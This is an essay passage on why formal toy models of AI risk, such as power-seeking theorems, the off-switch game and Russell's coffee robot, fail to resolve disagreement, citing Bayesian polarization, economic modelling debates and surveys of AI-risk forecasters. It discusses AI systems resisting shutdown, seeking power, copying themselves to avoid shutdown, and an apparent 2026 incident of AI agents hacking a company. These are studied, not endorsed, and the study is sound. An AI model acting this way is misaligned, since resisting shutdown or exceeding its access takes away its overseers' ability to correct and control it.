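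Another reader of the 2023 post argued that the theory can justify almost any outcome unless errors are assumed to be independent of the true value. That is too pessimistic about reward models, since Gao and colleagues correctly predicted the curve for 60,000 answers without knowing how the errors depended on the true value. But they were extending a curve for the same kind of system. A forecast for a much more capable agent would need evidence that the curve keeps its shape.

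## Why one model can persuade one side and not the other

Two people can check the same proof, agree that it contains no mistake, and end up disagreeing more than they did before. Stubbornness is sometimes the cause, but this can also happen when both people reason correctly.

### One proof, two updates

Suppose Nina and Omar each think there is a 50% chance that advanced AI will be dangerous. Then someone proves that agents in a small model tend to seek power. The theorem is true whether or not real AI is dangerous, so its truth alone can't be evidence about the danger. But Nina and Omar may learn something from the fact that researchers could find such a proof in a reasonable-looking model.

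Nina thinks a proof like this is twice as likely to be available if the danger is real. By Bayes' rule, the proof doubles her odds, raising her estimate from 50% to 67%. Omar suspects that people resort to tiny models when realistic ones show nothing alarming. He thinks the proof is twice as likely to be available if the danger is not real, so his estimate falls from 50% to 33%. A third person, who thinks a determined researcher could find such a model whether or not the danger is real, stays at 50%. Zador came close to this view in 2019 when he pointed out that 642 and −638 also add up to 4.

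Nina and Omar disagree here about what the proof is evidence for, so it isn't surprising that they move apart. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, found that people can move apart even if they agree about what the evidence supports, as long as they disagree about some third fact. In one of their examples, two spectators glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and see that white is winning. One believes Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the stronger player, while the other believes Jones is playing white and concludes that Jones is.

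For Nina and Omar, the third fact could be how researchers choose their models. Suppose they both accept these figures:

| How researchers choose models | Chance of a proof if AI is dangerous | Chance of a proof if it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| They simplify realistic systems | 80% | 40% |
| They use toy models when realistic ones show nothing | 40% | 80% |

If Nina is 90% sure of the first row, she thinks the chance of a proof is 76% if AI is dangerous and 44% if it isn't, so her estimate of the danger rises to 63%. If Omar is 90% sure of the second row, his estimate falls to 37%. To find out why their estimates moved in opposite directions, they would have to discuss researchers' habits, which are not part of the proof.

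Jern and his co-authors were responding to a long line of psychology experiments. In the best-known one, from 1979, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies, one finding that it deters crime and one that it doesn't. Both groups became more confident in their original view. Jern and colleagues describe a supporter who is 80% sure that the death penalty deters crime but thinks most experts disagree. She can attribute the unwelcome study to the researchers' bias, and in their example her confidence rises to 88%. An opponent with the mirror-image beliefs falls from 20% to 12%.

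Jern and colleagues don't claim that the people in the 1979 experiment reasoned this way. They ran an experiment with 417 people, who had to diagnose a patient from two contradictory test results. In one version, the background information made it correct to become more confident in the initial diagnosis. When they also asked which test was more likely to be accurate, 43% of people in this version became more confident, compared with 22% in a version where confidence should have stayed the same. Without that extra question, the most common response was to become less confident. They called these results "qualified support" for their account.

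Bayes' rule also limits how far anyone can use it to justify their response to a proof. Suppose Omar thinks there is a 50% chance that AI is dangerous, and that the chance of a proof is 40% if it is and 80% if it isn't, so he expects a proof with probability 60%. If one appears, his estimate of the danger falls to 33%, but if researchers try and fail to find one, it must rise to 75%. Weighted by their chances, these two estimates average to his original 50%, as the rule requires. If he would lower his estimate after a proof but wouldn't raise it after a failure, he is breaking the rule.

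In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst objects to accounts like the one in the 2014 paper because, under the standard Bayesian rules, nobody can rationally predict which way their own opinion will move. Dorst thinks predictable polarization can still be rational, but that explaining how requires giving up some of the standard assumptions. So a researcher who expects every new toy model to strengthen her view, whatever it shows, can't appeal to ordinary Bayesian reasoning.

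### Could the model's world exist?

Most critics in the disputes over alignment's toy models doubted that the models resembled real systems; they weren't suspicious of how researchers had chosen them. Economists have argued about this problem for decades. In *Credible Worlds*, Sugden (2000) approaches it as someone who had built models for much of his career and sometimes wondered whether he was just playing a game, and he notes that chess was once a model of warfare.

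His two main examples are Schelling's segregation grid and George Akerlof's 1970 model of a used-car market, in which sellers know the quality of their own cars and buyers know only the average quality of the cars on sale. Every car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner, so every car ought to change hands. But at a price of $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. If quality is spread evenly, those cars are worth an average of $500 to their owners and $750 to buyers, so buyers refuse to pay $1,000. The same happens at any other price, so nobody trades. If buyers and sellers know equally little, trade takes place.

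Akerlof's paper offered no evidence that sellers of nearly new cars know much more than buyers, yet economists regard it as a major contribution. Sugden's explanation is that Akerlof built an imaginary market rather than simplifying a real one, and that readers make an "inductive leap" from it to real markets because they can believe it might exist. He compares this to a realistic novel, whose readers don't expect the events to have happened but object if someone acts out of character. A model's assumptions should likewise fit together and fit what we know about how the world works.

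LeCun didn't dispute the algebra in the coffee robot model. His main complaint was that he couldn't believe anyone would design such a robot, whereas Russell thought such designers already existed.

Sugden's other reason for making the leap is robustness, which means that the result still holds when the model is changed. Schelling's grid still produces segregation under different rules and starting positions, and Sugden is confident that it would with triangles instead of squares. Robustness is easier to argue about productively than credibility, because anyone can change an assumption and check whether the result holds. The power-seeking result held without optimal agents, but it failed under some changes to how the modeller counted the ways of being switched off. As Sugden points out, though, robustness only connects one model to other models, so somebody still has to make the leap from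 the models to the world.

### Chameleons

People can also make that leap without admitting it. In *Chameleons*, Pfleiderer (2020) complains that economists and policymakers apply the conclusions of some models to the real economy even though the models' assumptions have only a dubious connection to it. He accepts in *Camaleones* (Pfleiderer 2014), a Spanish translation of an earlier version, that every model needs to simplify, though he opens with a joke about an economist who is stranded with tins of soup and no way to open them, and who proposes assuming a tin opener.

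*Chameleon Models and Their Dangers* (Foss, 2014) reproduces Pfleiderer's account of how a model becomes a chameleon. A theorist proves that X follows from certain assumptions. Others write that the theorist "shows that X", and some start to treat X as a plausible claim about the world. When a sceptic challenges the assumptions, they reply that all models have unrealistic assumptions, or that X should be taken seriously until a test proves it false. They thus defend the assumptions as mere simplifications while still drawing conclusions as if those assumptions described reality well enough.

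Pessimists and optimists can both cite a model's conclusion as if it applied to real AI, then excuse the assumptions behind it. A pessimist could cite the power-seeking theorems as showing that AI will seek power, then dismiss the question of which goals training produces as a technicality. An optimist could cite the off-switch game as showing that uncertain machines will let people switch them off, then excuse its assumption that the machine has sound beliefs about people by saying that every model simplifies. The original papers contain warnings against both conclusions, but a one-line citation can easily leave them out.

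Sugden's robustness test is whether a model's main result depends on a given assumption. Akerlof assumed that buyers don't mind risk, and Sugden sees no way in which the main result depends on that, so the assumption is only a simplification. The off-switch result does depend on the robot's beliefs about people, as Carey showed by giving the robot incorrect beliefs. Anyone who applies that result to a real system therefore has to argue that the model's assumption about those beliefs holds for that system.

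Pfleiderer's remedy is to filter out models with dubious assumptions before anyone tests them or bases policy on them. Hatcher and Minford (2023), in *Chameleon models in economics*, would rather test the models rigorously against data. Testing seems better for parts of alignment. Pfleiderer's filter might have excluded Kwa and colleagues' theorem about heavy-tailed errors as far-fetched, but they measured the tails of real reward models and learned something. Testing alone can't settle a claim about human extinction, because nobody should test that directly.

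### When realism doesn't matter

A toy model can refute the claim that something can never happen, however artificial the model is, because one counterexample is enough. Two psychologists had written that belief polarization was "in contrast to any normative strategy imaginable", and Jern and colleagues showed that this was wrong with a network of three variables. To check that their examples weren't rare exceptions, they also generated thousands of random networks of the three kinds that allow polarization. Between about 5% and 12% of these produced it, depending on the set-up.

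Toy models have refuted claims on both sides of the alignment debate. Stuart Russell's example of a robot told to fetch coffee shows that a machine doesn't need a survival instinct to resist being switched off, since it can't fetch the coffee once it is off. "The Off-Switch Game" describes a robot that has a goal but lets a human switch it off, which refutes the claim that any machine with a goal would resist. If a claim is about every possible machine, calling the model unrealistic doesn't rescue it, because a single counterexample is enough to refute it.

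But people can almost always retreat to a weaker claim. Instead of saying that a machine without a survival instinct could never turn on people, they can say that it won't happen with machines that competent engineers would build, and an artificial example doesn't count against that. The retreat is often reasonable, since the weaker claim may be what they cared about all along. It also explains why a successful counterexample so often shifts a dispute from whether something can happen to how often it does, without narrowing the disagreement.

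### What a small problem leaves out

Alignment researchers disagree about the value of toy problems in general, as well as about particular models. Defenders on the field's online forums argue that a toy problem takes few resources, so more people can work on it and try more ideas. It can also isolate one part of a difficulty, so researchers can make progress on it without solving the rest. New methods often perform badly at first, and researchers can use a standard set of small problems to judge which ones deserve more funding. They can discard any solution that fails on larger models.

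The case for isolating a difficulty is strongest when the alternative is an experiment on a very large model, where so much is going on that a good result may have nothing to do with the idea that inspired it. One researcher argued that this had happened often in deep learning, and recommended first describing the intuition, then demonstrating it in a formal model, and then looking for the effect in real data.

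Another researcher replied that it is generally better to practise on something as close to the real thing as possible. He argued that some solutions may depend on details of how large models behave, and that nobody will discover those solutions in a small model. He admitted that large models cost more and take longer, and he didn't reject toy environments altogether. A harsher critic blamed toy problems, along with hand-picked tasks and methods that don't scale, for a lack of progress in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks.

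A more basic objection is that a toy problem may leave out what makes the real problem hard. One forum commenter disputed the usual assumption that people can study the parts separately and combine the answers later. The commenter argued that removing an essential part can make a system harder to understand, because the modeller then invents complicated explanations for behaviour that the missing part would have explained easily. Another thought this especially likely with minds. Several parts of a mind may each be able to veto an action, so a model that leaves out a few could get the overall behaviour completely wrong.

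This objection is hard to assess, since nobody has a list of the essential parts. But it does imply that a toy model is most useful when both sides already agree about what the difficulty is. The box grid helped people compare penalties for side effects because they all wanted an agent that would avoid unnecessary damage. The off-switch game was less useful to Yudkowsky because he thought the difficulty was giving a machine the right beliefs, and the game starts after that has been done.

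Researchers also disagree about what success in a test environment would mean. One distinguished between testing a trained model, which is then deployed, and testing a training method, which engineers then use to train a new model from scratch. The first is risky because a model that has learned to help the inhabitants of a simulation hasn't necessarily learned to help people. The second could also fail because a method might reliably produce well-behaved systems in simulations and badly behaved ones outside. He would trust the tests much more if they confirmed a theory that already predicted success. Another researcher, who expected engineers to rely mostly on trial and error, as they usually have in deep learning, thought simulations should cover a wider range of conditions than the real world does. The two could therefore see the same agent pass the same test and disagree about what to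 do next.

### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes an unusually careful attempt to find out how much arguments change people's minds about AI risk. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. The worried participants were all experts in the field. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", generalists with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. For eight weeks they read, wrote and talked to each other. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

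| Median chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% |

Even the small fall in the second row wasn't clearly due to the debate. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, because each group could summarize the other's arguments well.

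The groups differed in what they counted as evidence. The sceptics typically didn't find theoretical arguments persuasive, but said they would change their estimates if real systems showed the dangerous behaviour the theory predicted. The worried group gave more weight to arguments with several logical steps.

A toy model can prove one step of an argument without bringing two people closer to agreement. Suppose an argument for catastrophe has five steps that must all hold. Someone who gives each step a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, ends up at 59%, while someone who gives each 60% ends up at 8%. If a theorem then proves one of the steps, the first person rises to 66% and the second to 13%. Both accept the proof and raise their estimates, but the gap between them grows slightly in percentage points.

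The institute also asked participants to find questions whose answers, by 2030, would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. The institute expected the answer to reduce the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. That is a reduction of only about 5%, even though the question was about real systems. The forecasts are from 2023, so they don't show how the sceptics reacted to the incidents of 2026, such as OpenAI's agents hacking Hugging Face.

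Much of the disagreement was about timing and background assumptions. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important thinking by 2100. But the median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the fact that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. The study later appeared in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025).

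People who disagree about the probability of a catastrophe can still agree about what to do. One sceptic in the project thought a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high". This sceptic had a low estimate of the risk and a low tolerance for it. Bengio had guessed in 2019 that LeCun and Russell might differ mainly in how much risk they would tolerate. *Why They Disagree*, an INSEAD working paper about AI debates on Lex Fridman's podcast, separates definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. A toy model can make definitions precise and show what follows from causal assumptions, but it doesn't change people's moral premises.

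### Who has heard of instrumental convergence?

The participants in that debate had read the arguments, but many AI researchers may not have. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people, mostly academics who work on machine learning, and found that 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. Another 21% knew the idea well or fairly well. (The abstract gives 21% as the share who had *heard* of it, but the detailed results don't support that.) People who don't know the term probably haven't studied theorems about it, so the power-seeking results are unlikely to have settled or entrenched disagreements for a large part of the field.

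People could still believe the conclusion without knowing the theory. In the sample, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI. Those who knew the term well were less likely to think future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own (29% versus 41% of the others). They were also less likely to think people overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers.

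Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research, but it is equally possible that people who already worry about AI go and read about it. Part of the pattern must come from the safety researchers in the sample, who know the vocabulary because it is their job.

In a small experiment within the survey, Field randomly assigned each person one of four short readings and asked about their beliefs before and after. Three were warnings, by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a *WIRED* article that didn't mention existential risk. People found Russell's the most convincing, but none of the readings clearly changed their opinions. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per reading, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The response rate was about 10%, and people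 interested in AI safety may have been more likely to answer.

Field compares the division he found with one drawn by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. People who take an "engineering" approach extrapolate from the systems they have, while people who take a "philosophy" approach think about the limit of very advanced systems and are willing to use thought experiments that no current system could carry out. An optimal agent in an MDP is such a limit, so it makes sense that the second group finds it informative and the first asks, as LeCun did, what it has to do with any existing machine.

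### Agreeing on the test first

Researchers in other fields have tried to settle disputes by designing studies together. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, heard from 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 such projects, mostly in psychology and economics. About 34% said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. One participant said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". No participant said that the results favoured their opponent.

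The results probably make the method look better than it is, since everyone in the sample had finished or nearly finished a project. But participants valued having to agree in advance on what a good study would look like, instead of arguing afterwards about data that only one side had collected. Work on toy models seldom starts with such an agreement. Usually one side builds and publishes a model, and the other side then explains what is wrong with it. The comparison of penalties on the box grid came closer to a joint test.

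None of these studies can show how a particular model affected anyone's opinion. Field's readings were prose, and the forecasters read and discussed many arguments at once. Individual accounts, such as Turner's of his own theorems, are more specific, but someone who spent thousands of hours on a model is not a typical reader. A proper test could give half of a group of researchers the off-switch game and the other half an unrelated proof. Everyone would first write down what they expected and how each possible result would change their estimates.

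A survey of how a formal model changed researchers' views would need separate questions about the model itself, trained systems and catastrophe. A researcher might become certain that the robot in the game defers, slightly more hopeful that a trained system would, and no less worried about catastrophe. A survey that asked only about catastrophe would record no change in her views.
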